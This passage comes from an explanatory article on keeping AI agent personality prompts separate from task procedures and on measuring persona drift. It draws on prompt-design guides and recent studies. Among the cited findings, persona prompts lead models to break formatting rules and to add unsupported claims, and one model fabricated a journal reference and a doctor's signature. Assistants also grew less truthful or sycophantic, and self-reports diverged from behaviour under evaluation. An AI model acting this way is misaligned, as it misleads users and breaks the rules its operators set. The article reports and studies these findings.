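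OpenClaw does separate detailed procedures more thoroughly. Users can store them in "skill" files, which the agent loads only when a task calls for them. If a travel assistant kept its itinerary format in a skill file, the format wouldn't be in the prompt during a conversation about the weather, but the persona text still would. Zhang recommends this arrangement because the files that load every session typically take up 10–15% of the available context, the amount of text the model can work with at once.

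Each main file contains material that could belong in the other. OpenClaw lists "call out bad ideas early" among the good rules for SOUL.md, though it affects when the agent interrupts a task to object. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes AGENTS.md as covering when to speak and stay quiet. An agent whose SOUL.md makes it talkative could still seem reserved if AGENTS.md has it stay out of most group conversations.

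The rules are also written in a particular tone. OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md* template opens with "This folder is home", calls a setup file the agent's "birth certificate" and tells the agent to work out who it is. A user who writes a dry, formal *SOUL.md* but keeps this template gives the model two different examples of how to sound.

### A task the assistant never receives

*Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking* left the task out of the prompt. Participants received their tasks on printed handouts, and the assistant learned about a task only from what the participant typed. One handout asked for a six-day summer trip to Turkey with a £1,000 budget excluding flights, mid-range comfort, relaxing activities and one adventurous element. The other tasks were choosing a smartphone and checking claims about a three-day detox diet.

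With this design, the same personality prompt works for all three tasks without edits, and instructions about a trip to Turkey can't conflict with instructions to be outgoing. The assistant also has no information about the task that the participant lacks. However, the participant has to describe the task to the assistant, and some people include more detail than others. In a sample conversation from the study's chat interface, the user's first message gives the budget and the six days but not the relaxing activities or the adventure. The assistant then asks about the main goal of the trip. How much of the handout the assistant learns depends partly on whether it asks, and a personality prompt can affect that.

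The prompts still contained some procedure. In early trials, the assistants gave such complete answers that there was little left to discuss, so the researchers gave all three the same conversation policy, which kept early replies short and limited direct questions. The limit on questions constrains an assistant meant to show its personality through active follow-up more than it constrains a neutral one.

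The method suits experiments better than most products. A company can't rely on customers to follow written instructions to make the agent verify their identity before it issues a refund.

### Choosing the content before the wording

Many older dialogue systems chose what to say in one component and how to say it in another. François Mairesse and Marilyn Walker's PERSONAGE, from 2007, generated restaurant recommendations in introverted and extraverted styles by adjusting numerical settings for features such as sentence structure, hedges and exclamations. But some settings controlled content, including how many facts to mention and how positive they should be, so an extraverted recommendation could differ from an introverted one in content as well as style.

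The Roosevelt exhibit has a modern version of this arrangement. When a visitor asks Roosevelt what he thinks of social media, a model called the picker chooses a related theme from his own time, reaching the people directly. It then selects one of 108 stories prepared for the exhibit, writes a search query for the archive and adds a short note on why the story is relevant. A second model, the speaker, receives all this with the persona prompt and writes the answer, in which Roosevelt compares social media to the newspapers, which he calls his "bully pulpit".

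The museum can improve the picker without rewriting Roosevelt's voice. Replacing Roosevelt would be harder, because the stories the picker chooses from are about him. The picker's choice guides the answer, but the speaker composes it and can drop part of the story or add to it.

A stricter design would have one model write a complete, neutral reply and a second model restyle it. The *Prompting guide* from ElevenLabs, a company that makes voice agents, includes a small-scale case of rewriting a finished reply. Speech software often mispronounces digits and symbols, so "$1,000" has to be converted to "one thousand dollars". By default, the language model does this as it writes, following an instruction in the system prompt. This adds no delay, but the model sometimes fails to do it, and it may also pass "john at gmail dot com" to a customer database that needs a proper address. A separate program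 can instead convert the text after the model has finished. ElevenLabs describes this as more reliable. It leaves the prompt and the written transcript unchanged but adds a slight delay.

Adding a whole personality through restyling would offer similar protection. The first model would decide which question to ask, which tool to use and when to stop without seeing the persona text. Developers could test those decisions once, then add a restyler that makes the replies warm or formal.

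The drawbacks would be greater than for numbers, because a personality has no single correct output. Suppose a neutral travel planner writes, "Which dates suit you? I can't quote prices." A warm restyler might rephrase the question about dates nicely but leave out the sentence about prices. Developers would need to check that each rewrite kept the facts, the refusals and the question. A restyler also can't express the parts of a personality that involve decisions, such as a curious agent's extra question, unless it is allowed to change the content, which would remove the protection.

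A restyler that needed the complete draft would also make Roosevelt slower to reply, because he currently starts speaking before the model has finished writing, on average 2.8 seconds after the visitor releases the button. Wang and colleagues have a model that reviews Roosevelt's lines and could revise or block them, but by default it only observes while he speaks, because they did not want a safety check to make him fall silent.

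Restyling also doesn't stop the personality from affecting later replies, because the user responds to the restyled message. Developers must also decide which version of each reply to keep in the history. Keeping the restyled version exposes the first model to the personality, while keeping the neutral draft gives it a record that doesn't match what the user read.

### What product guides recommend

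In its guide, ElevenLabs recommends a single prompt with clearly separated sections for ordinary voice agents. Its sample support agent has headings for personality, environment, tone, goal, guardrails (rules it must never break), tools and error handling. ElevenLabs says clear boundaries prevent "instruction bleed", in which a rule meant for one context affects another, but the guide gives no test results.

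Its own examples show how hard it is to sort instructions into personality and procedure. The support agent's tone section includes an instruction to check after a complex step that the customer has understood, which adds a question to the procedure. The billing specialist's personality section describes the agent only as working for Acme Corp and handling payments, refunds and subscriptions. Replacing that section with "You are cheerful and patient" would delete the agent's job description.

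ElevenLabs separates personality from procedure more firmly by keeping some of the procedure outside the system prompt. The platform's settings control the mechanics of turn-taking and the languages an agent can speak, so a designer can make an agent as talkative as they like without changing either.

Microsoft's *Content engineering* also divides a prompt into parts (role, task, rules and example output), but it states that personality, voice and tone "aren't separate from the system prompt". The way a designer writes the role, task and rules "directly shapes how the AI sounds". For example, one of its sample task instructions is to write a summary in three bullet points of under 15 words each. This formatting requirement also keeps the agent from sounding chatty.

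The rules in Microsoft's template affect personality even more directly, because they forbid praise such as "Great question". The trip planner's high-agreeableness keys require praise where appropriate, so pasting them into Microsoft's template would make the personality contradict the rules, even if the two were under separate headings.

Two later Microsoft pages separate the writing of personality and task instructions more, but don't claim that their effects are separate. *Define system-level behavior* tells designers to set the persona, voice and tone once in the system prompt, and to put the information each task requires in that task's workflow. It also ranks the agent's boundaries above its tone, whereas the trip planner puts personality ahead of the planning steps. *Define task behavior patterns* recommends writing each task as a standalone unit with a trigger, ordered steps, an output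 format and instructions for failures, so that designers can reuse it in other prompts.

The personality then comes back in through what Microsoft calls the role mode. Microsoft's *Define tone and context behavior* tells designers to choose between a warm, conversational "Digital Worker" and a concise "Assistive" agent before they settle the tone. According to Microsoft's *Design interaction behavior*, the wording of each turn should match that choice. If a traveller hasn't given a budget, both agents should ask for it in one question. The Digital Worker may also nudge the traveller gently, while the Assistive agent keeps social talk to a minimum, so the mode can affect what the agent does between the required steps.

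The two companies' advice is compatible as a way of organising a prompt. Headings help people find and replace instructions, whether or not they also stop one instruction from affecting another. ElevenLabs also claims that headings change how the model applies the instructions, which can be tested only by comparing agents' behaviour.

The table compares the designs. All of them supply the persona text for every in-character reply, but the restyling design gives it only to the second model.

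| Design | What designers can swap alone | How often the model sees the persona text | Main leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layered prompt (Roosevelt exhibit) | Adult or child version; persona text, for new sessions | Every reply | General safety rules sit in the persona core |
| Modules with stages (Deep Persona) | Personality module, in part | Every reply | Stages change the character; vocabulary sits with procedure |
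| Fixed character, new instructions each turn (Lilo) | Difficulty and coaching phase | Whenever that character replies | Difficulty sets how stubborn the character is |
| Separate files (OpenClaw) | Either file; skill files | Every reply | Both files enter one prompt, and each affects the other's job |
| Task on paper | Task or personality | Every reply | Users pass on different parts of the task |
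| Picker and speaker (Roosevelt exhibit) | The picker | Every reply, by the speaker | The speaker can alter the chosen content |
| Restyling a finished reply | The restyler | Every reply, by the second model only | Rewrites can drop or change content; users respond to the style |

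## Whether dividing the prompt also divides the behaviour

A divided prompt separates personality from procedure in the text, but it may not separate their effects on behaviour. The effects are separate if a new personality changes the agent's manner but not how well it does the task, and a new task doesn't change the personality. To check this, researchers have to run conversations with every combination of at least two personalities and two procedures, and measure what the agent does in each.

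### Crossing two personalities with two procedures

Call the personalities A and B and the procedures 1 and 2. A1 is the average result when an agent with personality A follows procedure 1, and the labels for the other three combinations work the same way. The interaction is

$$(A1 - B1) - (A2 - B2)$$

A1 − B1 is the effect of personality under procedure 1, and A2 − B2 is its effect under procedure 2. If the two effects are equal, the interaction is zero.

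Suppose personality A is warm and personality B is reserved. Procedure 1 is a booking with five fixed questions, and procedure 2 is open-ended planning, in which the agent decides what to ask. The success rates in this table are invented.

| Invented example | Procedure | Warm (A) | Reserved (B) | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, fixed booking | 80% | 90% | −10 |
| First | 2, open planning | 60% | 70% | −10 |
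| Second | 1, fixed booking | 88% | 90% | −2 |
| Second | 2, open planning | 55% | 70% | −15 |

In the first example the interaction is −10 − (−10) = 0, yet the warm agent fails ten more travellers in every hundred than the reserved one. A zero interaction means only that warmth has the same effect on success under both procedures. If personality had no effect on success, A1 would equal B1 and A2 would equal B2.

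In the second example, the interaction is −2 − (−15) = 13 points. A designer who tested the warm agent only on fixed bookings would expect it to lose 2 points in open planning, but it would lose 15. When the interaction is this large, designers have to retest each combination of personality and procedure.

Researchers can fill the same four cells with warmth ratings instead of success rates. A1 − B1 then measures how distinct the two personalities are under procedure 1. A nonzero interaction means they are easier to tell apart under one procedure than under the other.

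Whether there is an interaction can depend on the scale. Going from 60% to 70% raises the odds of success from 1.5 to about 2.3, a factor of 1.6, while going from 80% to 90% raises them from 4 to 9, a factor of 2.25. The first example therefore has no interaction in percentage points but does have one in odds.

Interactions also take a lot of data to estimate. With 50 conversations per combination and success rates near 80%, the margin of error is about 22 points, and reducing it to five points takes nearly 1,000 conversations per combination. The trip planner had 50 conversations per agent and only one procedure, so its completion rates can't be used to estimate an interaction at all.

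*Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking* has a suitable design, which crosses three assistants with three tasks. Each participant used every assistant once and did every task once, in balanced pairings, and knew the assistants only by planet names. The researchers predicted that the effects of personality would differ when people explored options, compared products and checked claims.

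### What a persona changes in the work

*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes a simpler comparison, between requests with a persona and the same requests without one. The requests came from real chat logs in which users had asked a model to answer as, for example, a cardiologist or a data scientist. Both versions of each request carried the same one to three rules that a program could check, such as using no commas or writing exactly eight sentences. A simulated user then continued each conversation for up to five rounds. The researchers tested eight models on about 1,340 pairs of conversations each.

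A language model scored the replies from 1 to 5, using checklists that did not mention the role. The table gives results for four of the models, first without a persona and then with one.

| Model | Expert depth | Procedural completeness | Prompts with every rule followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 3.24 → 4.20 | 3.78 → 4.58 | 84.5% → 55.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.45 → 3.83 | 3.89 → 4.40 | 78.4% → 58.3% |
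| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.28 → 3.80 | 4.16 → 4.35 | 89.4% → 60.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.26 → 3.25 | 4.05 → 3.82 | 74.9% → 58.0% |

Seven of the eight models scored higher on expert depth and completeness with a persona, although Llama 3.3's gain in depth was small enough to be due to chance. The gains shrank but remained when Ji and colleagues compared replies of similar length. One user wanted code to detect and prevent sepsis in patients with brain or spinal injuries. Without a role, the model described a generic prediction program. When the request included "as a data scientist", the model added that the standard fluid treatment for sepsis can be dangerous after a brain injury.

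All eight models broke the rules more often with a persona, and the share of prompts on which they followed every rule fell by 17 to 30 percentage points. Personas also made replies longer, but adjusting for length barely changed the effect. Compliance fell most for rules about the body of the reply, including forbidden words, length limits and fixed closing phrases, and less for rules about titles and section labels. In one example, a user asked for a text-search pattern and banned commas from the reply. Without a persona, the model gave only the pattern. As an "analyst", it added an explanation containing four commas, including some in a note confirming that the pattern had no commas.

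The trip planner's limit of one question mark per message is a similar rule, because it applies to everything the agent writes. A fixed closing phrase also resembles a command that ends the chat. If personality layers have the same effect as these roles, such rules are the first to test.

The loss in factuality was much smaller. Without checking outside sources, Ji and colleagues scored how well replies avoided unsupported statistics, citations, names and other specifics. Adding a persona changed this score by between −0.12 and +0.05 on the five-point scale, and GPT-5.4's score improved. But when a judge compared paired replies directly, it preferred the persona version on this measure in only 22% to 36% of comparisons across six models.

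In the Qwen models, the difference in factuality scores disappeared after the researchers adjusted for reply length. Personas seem to cause unsupported claims mainly by making replies longer and more detailed. This explains the lower scores, but users still receive the longer, less factual replies. In an extreme case, a model without a role refused to write a medical case study that referred to nonexistent images. When given the role of "Medical Researcher", it wrote the study and later added an unsupported journal reference and a doctor's approval signature.

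These personas were professions, and asking for a cardiologist's answer partly means asking for different content. An instruction to be warm might improve the work less and lead to fewer broken rules. After the first message, the simulated user was responding to different replies in the two conditions, so differences in later rounds reflect the whole conversation, not just the role phrase. The conversations were also shorter than the 100 rounds over which *Persistent Personas?* tracked instruction following.

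### Details that should make no difference

A model's favourite colour shouldn't affect its answer about medicine, though its profession reasonably may. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested nine open-weight models on 27 tasks covering general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, with 21,575 questions in all. Some prompts gave the model one of twelve names, such as Gustavo or Yumi, and others gave it one of six favourite colours.

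For each task, the researchers compared the worst-performing name or colour with the no-persona baseline. The difference was statistically significant in 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model and on whether the detail was a name or a colour. The difference was usually a loss, at most almost 30 percentage points. Choosing the worst of twelve names makes some loss likely by chance alone, but a separate analysis that did not select the worst cases also found significant average losses for irrelevant personas.

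This result is directly relevant to personality layers because they often include a name, but the models are old and the tasks were single questions with known answers. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026) reports a similar problem in multi-step tasks, where GPT-4o-mini's scores fell by up to 19% with racial personas irrelevant to the task.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues also tried to prevent the losses. In one method, they instructed the model not to let irrelevant attributes affect the quality of its answer. In another, the model answered without a persona and then revised the answer with one. The methods made the two largest models, with at least 70 billion parameters, less sensitive to irrelevant details, but lowered the smaller models' performance. Revising a first answer also weakened the effect of relevant attributes, such as education.

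### Decisions that accuracy scores miss

An agent's accuracy can stay the same while its decisions change. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Just Style*, trained versions of four small models to favour either "Thinking" or "Feeling", two opposite preferences from the Myers–Briggs personality test. They then tested the models on science, reading comprehension and arithmetic. Of 24 changes in accuracy, 22 were smaller than 1.2 percentage points.

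The two versions nevertheless behaved very differently in conversations. When the smallest Llama model recommended films, the Feeling version asked for more information in 74.8% of its replies, compared with 5.9% for the Thinking version. In travel conversations, the Thinking version accepted 39.0% of proposals and the Feeling version 18.8%. Liu and colleagues also had the models interpret indirect answers to questions, and the Feeling version judged 72.4% of them unclear, compared with 2.7% for the Thinking version. All four models showed differences in the same directions.

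A travel assistant faces a similar decision when it asks for a final yes or no and the traveller writes, "I suppose that could work." An assistant with one personality might take this as a yes and make the booking, while an assistant with another might ask again. Testing their knowledge of hotels or their general ability wouldn't reveal this difference. Liu and colleagues changed the models through training, so a few sentences in a prompt may affect such decisions less.

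### The same personality in different tasks

Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026), in *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, provide enough results to calculate real interactions. They assigned the same very disagreeable personality to every agent in teams that wrote code or developed research ideas, and counted the milestones each team reached. In the interaction formula, A is the disagreeable teams, B is the teams with no assigned personality, procedure 1 is coding and procedure 2 is research.

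With GPT-4o, the disagreeable personality reduced the milestones reached by 1.6 in coding and 6.9 in research, an interaction of 5.4 milestones. With Claude Sonnet 4, it made almost no difference in either task, so the interaction was also close to zero. Keluskar and colleagues argue that the GPT-4o results differ between tasks because code has to satisfy the rules of a programming language however rudely the agents discuss it, while research ideas depend on the discussion itself. The comparison is rough, because the research teams were larger and milestones in the two tasks may not be worth the same.

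DeepSeek V3.1 lost 3.9 milestones in research and 3.3 in coding, and only the research loss was statistically significant. That does not establish an interaction, because establishing one requires a test of the difference between the two losses. The difference was only 0.7 milestones, though it would be about 2 with the second, lower coding baseline that the paper gives for this model.

Personality mattered most in bargaining. GPT-4o agents acting as buyer and seller reached a deal in 37% of runs with no assigned personality, 71% when they were very agreeable and 1% when they were very disagreeable. The very disagreeable agents still negotiated, moving away from their opening offer in 90% of runs, compared with 95% for agents with no assigned personality. But they almost never used the command that accepts an offer and ends the task.

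Part of this effect came from the wording. The disagreeable prompt used adjectives such as "unkind" and "harsh". When Keluskar and colleagues instead described the agents as direct, candid and sceptical of consensus, GPT-4o's agreement rate was 16%, still well below the baseline. A designer who wants a blunt agent should therefore avoid adjectives that suggest cruelty.

### When the customer has the personality

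*Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique, 2026) reports on 9,000 simulated conversations about booking hotels and restaurants. The assigned personality belonged to the simulated user, not the booking assistant. Depending on the condition, the assistant received no information about the user's personality, an instruction to adapt to the user's behaviour, or a description of the user's trait.

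The assistant made a correct booking in 85.27% of conversations. The success rate ranged from 75.66% with highly neurotic users to 95.22% with users low in conscientiousness. This range shows that some customers are harder to serve than others, but it doesn't show how a neurotic assistant would perform. Conversations where the user decided not to book also counted as failures, so some failures may not have been the assistant's fault.

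The study's comparison of the three conditions is more relevant to personality layers. Two language models rated the assistant's truthfulness from 1 to 5. The average was 4.71 without personality information, 4.61 with the instruction to adapt and 4.54 with the description. Both falls were statistically significant. An instruction about how to treat a user can therefore affect what an assistant claims about a hotel.

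For users high in openness, truthfulness fell from 4.56 to 3.95 when the assistant knew the trait. The judges still thought these users would prefer the informed assistant in 82% of comparisons, so a company that tracked only satisfaction would have counted the change as an improvement. With disagreeable users, knowing the trait lowered satisfaction, because the assistants built on Qwen3 and Gemini copied the users' hostility.

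Telling the assistant the user's trait raised booking success from 78.07% to 82.80% for restaurants but lowered it from 91.53% to 88.87% for hotels. With 1,500 conversations behind each rate, the 7.39-percentage-point difference between these effects is unlikely to be due to chance if the conversations are treated as independent. Shoaeinaeini and colleagues suggest that restaurant choices leave more room for personal taste, but point out that the two tasks also differ in other ways.

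### What the task changes in the personality

The task also influences the personality. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, GPT-5.2 played a chat partner, a salesperson in an electronics shop and a customer there, with the same trait descriptions in each role. The researchers generated 20 ten-turn conversations for each combination of conditions. Another model then rated the Big Five traits in the agent's messages.

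The table shows roughly how much of the variation in each rating was associated with the trait description, the role and the interaction between them. It covers the English conversations without extra style instructions.

| Rated trait | Trait description | Role | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 25.4% | 42.4% | 12.2% |
| Conscientiousness | 13.4% | 17.1% | 20.0% |
| Extraversion | 29.1% | 24.5% | 0.0% |
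| Agreeableness | 5.3% | 7.7% | 1.9% |
| Neuroticism | 92.6% | 3.1% | 0.9% |

For openness, role had a larger effect than the trait description. An agent with no assigned trait seemed more open as a chat partner than in the shop, presumably because selling a microwave oven leaves less room for imagination. For conscientiousness, the largest effect was the interaction between role and trait description. Agents in the shop seemed more conscientious even without a trait description, so the description may have added less there.

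The role had a large effect on how extraverted the agent seemed, but the effect was about the same with and without the trait description, with no detectable interaction between the two. Neuroticism depended almost entirely on the description. Among the salespeople, neuroticism was also the only assigned trait that made the agent's overall profile stand out from the others, which were all fairly similar.

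An instruction to be as emotional as possible also changed the ratings. It made chat partners with no assigned trait seem more agreeable but less conscientious and less emotionally stable. The trip planner's instruction to react emotionally is milder, but it could still make the high agent seem less organised than its keys specify.

A language model produced all these ratings. A second model's ratings correlated with them at .90 for neuroticism but only .50 for agreeableness, so the small effects on agreeableness are less certain than the large effect on neuroticism.

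*Personality Expression Across Contexts* (Han, Kwon and Gratch, 2026) compared personality expression in small talk, a refund dispute, a group decision and a conversation with someone upset. One agent had a high or low level of a single trait, and its partner had no assigned personality. A language model could detect the difference between high and low levels more easily in small talk and the group decision than in the other two settings.

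In the group decision, two agents started with opposite rankings of five artworks to save from a museum fire and tried to agree on one. The table shows how often the agents agreed in this task and in the refund dispute. The last column is the high–low difference in the dispute minus the high–low difference in the group decision.

| Trait | Refund dispute, high / low | Group decision, high / low | Interaction (points) |
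|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0% / 0% | 90% / 50% | −40 |
| Conscientiousness | 10% / 0% | 50% / 60% | +20 |
| Extraversion | 10% / 20% | 80% / 40% | −50 |
| Agreeableness | 20% / 0% | 90% / 70% | 0 |
| Neuroticism | 0% / 10% | 90% / 30% | −70 |

Agreeableness matches the first invented example, with a 20-point effect in both tasks and no interaction. Extraversion raised agreement by 40 points in the group decision and lowered it by 10 in the dispute. The exact figures deserve little weight because the rates are all multiples of 10%, so each may come from as few as ten conversations. Agreement was also so rare in the dispute that a personality could not reduce it much further.

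Word choice varied much less between settings. Agents high in agreeableness scored about 10.3 for positive emotional words in all four settings, and agents low in agreeableness scored about 4.6 or 4.7. So an agent can keep the same friendly vocabulary across tasks while its personality has quite different effects on what it agrees to.

### Influence that designers want

Personality instructions are meant to have some influence on the task. A cautious travel adviser that recommended the same 40-minute connection as an adventurous one, only in a more worried tone, would be of little use to a nervous traveller. Both OpenAI's tutorial and the trip planner's Personality Key cover decisions as well as tone. Luz de Araujo and colleagues argue that relevant attributes should affect a model's performance, that irrelevant ones shouldn't, and that expertise in the subject should never make performance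 worse.

Han and colleagues make a related case for variation between settings, using Whole Trait Theory. In this theory, a trait is a person's average across many momentary states, which vary with goals and situations. An extraverted person may joke at a party and be businesslike in a negotiation without having changed personality. On this view, the agents were adapting to their settings, although Han and colleagues say further work must show whether the changes are useful in the way they are for people.

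This is more convincing for tone than for outcomes. Few people would want small talk during a refund dispute. But the highly agreeable buyers in that dispute gave up more than 40% of the refund, while the disagreeable ones gave up less than 10%. A customer who chose a friendly agent for its tone probably did not intend it to give up more of her refund.

Designers therefore need to decide which differences they want before they test for them. For the travel assistant, wording, warmth and the amount of small talk should change with the personality. Recommendations may also change where several options are sound, so a cautious agent can suggest a longer connection. The departure time should stay the same. A curious agent may ask a sixth question, but it still has to collect the five required facts. Every agent should also stop under the same conditions, even a sociable one that might otherwise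 keep talking.

The interaction alone isn't enough to check all of this, because it would be zero for an agent that skipped the budget question equally often under both procedures. For facts, required steps and stopping, the difference between personalities should be close to zero under each procedure. Designers should set an acceptable margin in advance and run enough conversations to rule out anything larger, because a small test can easily miss a real difference. For manner, they should look for a clear difference between personalities under every procedure.

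Caution is harder to place because it can be a tone, a preference or a rule. If a company never wants its assistant to book a connection shorter than two hours, that limit belongs in the task instructions, so it will remain when someone replaces the cautious personality with an adventurous one.

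## How to measure whether a personality is still active

Two personalities can differ clearly over a whole conversation even if the difference comes entirely from the first few rounds. In *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) argue that AI agents hold an assigned persona through an entire negotiation better than people do. They suggest verifying personas with questionnaires, human ratings and analyses of the agents' messages, but report no test of their own. These methods can give different results for the same conversation because each measures a different part of what a personality does.

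| Measure | With a warm travel assistant | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report questionnaire | The assistant rates how well "considerate" describes it | Flat replies from an assistant that still describes itself as considerate |
| Fixed probe questions | It answers the same open questions early and late | Flat replies, for the same reason |
| Blind ratings of segments | Raters score a few messages for warmth without seeing the prompt | Traits that the assistant had no occasion to show |
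| Counts of linguistic features | A program counts thanks, exclamation marks or "we" | Meaning, and whether the words suit the moment |
| Choices in the task | Researchers record whether it offers alternatives or asks an extra question | Tone, and any round without a choice |

### What the model reports and what it does

The trip planner answered the questionnaire outside its chats, but researchers can also give a questionnaire partway through a conversation. They copy the conversation up to some round, add the questionnaire to the copy and discard the copy afterwards, so the questionnaire doesn't affect the original conversation.

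*LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase et al., 2026) used this method with five models. The models played students with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD symptoms who told a friend about their school day over nine rounds. After rounds 3, 6 and 9, each model completed a questionnaire about its own symptoms, scored from 0 to 36. Three language models also rated the previous three rounds on a matching observer form, without seeing the persona instructions. In free conversation, the high-symptom students' self-reports changed by 0.1 points between the first check and the last, while the observers' ratings fell by 4.0. For moderate symptoms, self-reports fell by 0.3 points and observers' ratings by 2.8.

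*Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of seven models, found the same split in 18-turn conversations about a working day. High-symptom personas rated themselves at 28.2 points at turn 6 and 28.4 at turn 18, but the observers' average rating fell from 17.5 to 14.0.

One likely reason questionnaire scores stay stable is that the persona description is still in the model's input when it takes the questionnaire. The model can answer an item about losing focus from the description's sentence about losing focus, whatever it has been writing in the meantime. A stable score therefore shows that the model can still describe its persona when asked, but a user would also want to know whether the persona still affects the rest of its writing.

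Questionnaires have other weaknesses. *ActTraitBench* (2026) cites evidence that models tend to agree with items even when the items conflict, and that leading models often give different results on a retest. *The Personality Trap* (2026) cites research finding that answers shift towards socially desirable traits once a model can infer that someone is evaluating it. Because of this bias, an assistant with a warm persona may keep reporting high agreeableness after its replies have stopped being warm.

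*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik et al., 2025) compared self-reports with behaviour more directly. The researchers gave 12 models an agreeable persona and measured sycophancy, which tends to accompany agreeableness in people. They recorded whether each model changed its answer to a moral dilemma when it saw the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion. They also gave the models a self-controlled persona and had them play a card game that measures risk-taking.

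The researchers then tested how well each measure could distinguish runs with a persona from ordinary runs. Self-reported agreeableness distinguished them easily, with coefficients of about 3.6 to 4.4 depending on the persona's wording. The coefficients ranged from −0.05 to 0.32 for sycophancy and from −0.14 to 0.20 for risk-taking. The personas changed the models' self-reports much more than their behavior.

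This study did not follow a personality through a conversation, and its standard was demanding because, even in people, broad traits seldom correlate with a specific behaviour above about .20. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, so they also asked 11 models about specific intentions, such as flipping cards carefully in the game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, intentions correlated with behaviour at about .40 across three tasks, similar to the figure for people, while Big Five scores predicted almost nothing. When they were in separate conversations, the correlation for sycophancy fell from .47 to −.07. Giving the models personas made their self-reports more consistent between conversations, but did not restore the correlation with behaviour in any model that had lost it.

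Better questionnaires may not be enough to make a model's self-reports predict its behaviour. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) turned questionnaire statements into closely matching situations and found that 25 models' self-reports still predicted their behaviour poorly. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports a similar mismatch with a questionnaire written specifically for language models.

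### How earlier answers affect later ones

Researchers who give a questionnaire inside a conversation also have to decide whether the model can see its earlier answers. *CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models a 120-item Big Five test twice, once with each item in isolation and once with all previous items and answers kept in the history.

Keeping the history usually made the answers more consistent. When the researchers changed the order of the answer options, GPT-4-Turbo gave the same score in all three runs on 45% of items without the history and 91% with it. But the history also changed the personality profile, most of all for GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo. A model can give consistent answers that differ from those it would have given without the earlier items.

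To see how much the models relied on the history, Sandhan and colleagues replaced every earlier answer in it with "neither accurate nor inaccurate", an option the models normally chose only two or three times in 120. The two GPT models then chose it 30 to 35 times, and Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B chose it every time. This shows why each check needs a fresh copy of the conversation. If the answers from round 3 are still in the history at round 9, the model may repeat them. The experiment used old models and a history that contained only the test itself, so it doesn't show how ten rounds of travel planning would affect the scores.

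The conversation history can contaminate scores, but it can also help. When GPT models played 32 well-known fictional characters, keeping the history brought their scores slightly closer to people's ratings of those characters.

### The SPASM probe, step by step

Probe questions replace the rating scale with open answers. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, describe a system for simulating conversations between a client with a persona and a second agent who responds. They measure the client's persona drift as follows:

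1. Before the conversation, they give the model its system prompt and ask three questions, with the randomness setting at zero. The questions concern the values behind its decisions, how it copes with stress, and "What motivates you at this stage of your life?"
2. They save the answers as the reference.
3. At set points in the conversation, they make a side call, a separate request to the same model with the same system prompt and the history so far. They ask the same three questions again, and neither the questions nor the answers enter the main conversation.
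4. An embedding model converts each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Answers with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.
5. They calculate the distance between each new answer and the first one.

The distance is

$$\text{drift}_t = 1 - \cos\big(E(a_0), E(a_t)\big)$$

where $a_0$ is the first answer, $a_t$ is the answer at turn $t$, and $E$ is the embedding model. If the two vectors point the same way, the cosine is 1 and the drift is 0. A cosine of 0.9 gives a drift of 0.1.

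Luo and Laban used the probe to compare an ordinary transcript of the conversation history with a version that labelled each message from the agent's point of view, as its own or its partner's. With GPT-4o-mini, relabelling reduced drift on the stress question by 0.042, a fairly large effect relative to the variation between conversations. With DeepSeek, it made no reliable difference to the answers about motivation.

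The probe suits comparisons like this because the same flaws affect both conditions. A single drift score is harder to interpret, partly because the first answer comes before any conversation, whereas later answers can draw on everything discussed so far. When asked what guides its decisions, a travel assistant might mention kindness at the start, then kindness and the traveller's toddler by round 8. The score would rise even though the assistant is as warm as before. The score also has no direction, so it can't distinguish an assistant that has become colder from one that has become gushing. An assistant that never took on its persona could score close to zero by giving the same bland answers each time.

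The probe can also prompt the model to draw on its persona description. A question about values or coping makes that description directly relevant, even if the last several messages were about hotel prices. An assistant that has just written three curt replies could still answer that it loves making travellers feel welcome, because those words are in its prompt. A side call keeps the question out of the main conversation, but the question can still skew the answer. Asking it in the main conversation could also revive the personality researchers are trying to measure. Kocielnik and colleagues found that a questionnaire can change a model's later behaviour in the same conversation, and they recommend using separate sessions to predict how a model will behave in use.

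### Rating what the agent wrote

Blind ratings avoid reminding the agent of its personality because nobody asks it about itself. Raters read a segment of the conversation without the persona text and score the traits they see. Ideally they also don't know whether the segment came early or late, though details such as an itinerary will often reveal this.

The measured decline can depend on which part of the conversation is rated. In *Stable Personas*, raters scored all the text accumulated so far, so the ratings at turn 18 still included the first six turns, which may have masked part of the decline. The later study by Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues used separate three-round segments, and Leins and colleagues had four models rate separate four-turn segments.

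Raters can score only the behaviour that a segment contains. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues also ran scripted conversations, in which fixed prompts asked the student about lectures, group work and homework in random order, with two standard follow-up questions each. The observers' ratings of high-symptom students fell by 0.1 points in these conversations, compared with 4.0 in the free ones. The prompts may have kept the persona active, or they may only have given the student something relevant to talk about in every segment, whereas free conversations could move to subjects where attention problems don't come up. The researchers acknowledge that their results can't separate these explanations.

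The same problem would affect the travel assistant. Its first messages invite pleasantries and its last one is a timetable, so a drop in rated warmth could come from the change of task. Researchers can reduce the problem by creating similar occasions early and late in the conversation. For example, the traveller could mention a birthday in round 2 and an anniversary in the last round, and raters could compare the two replies.

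### Counting words and recording choices

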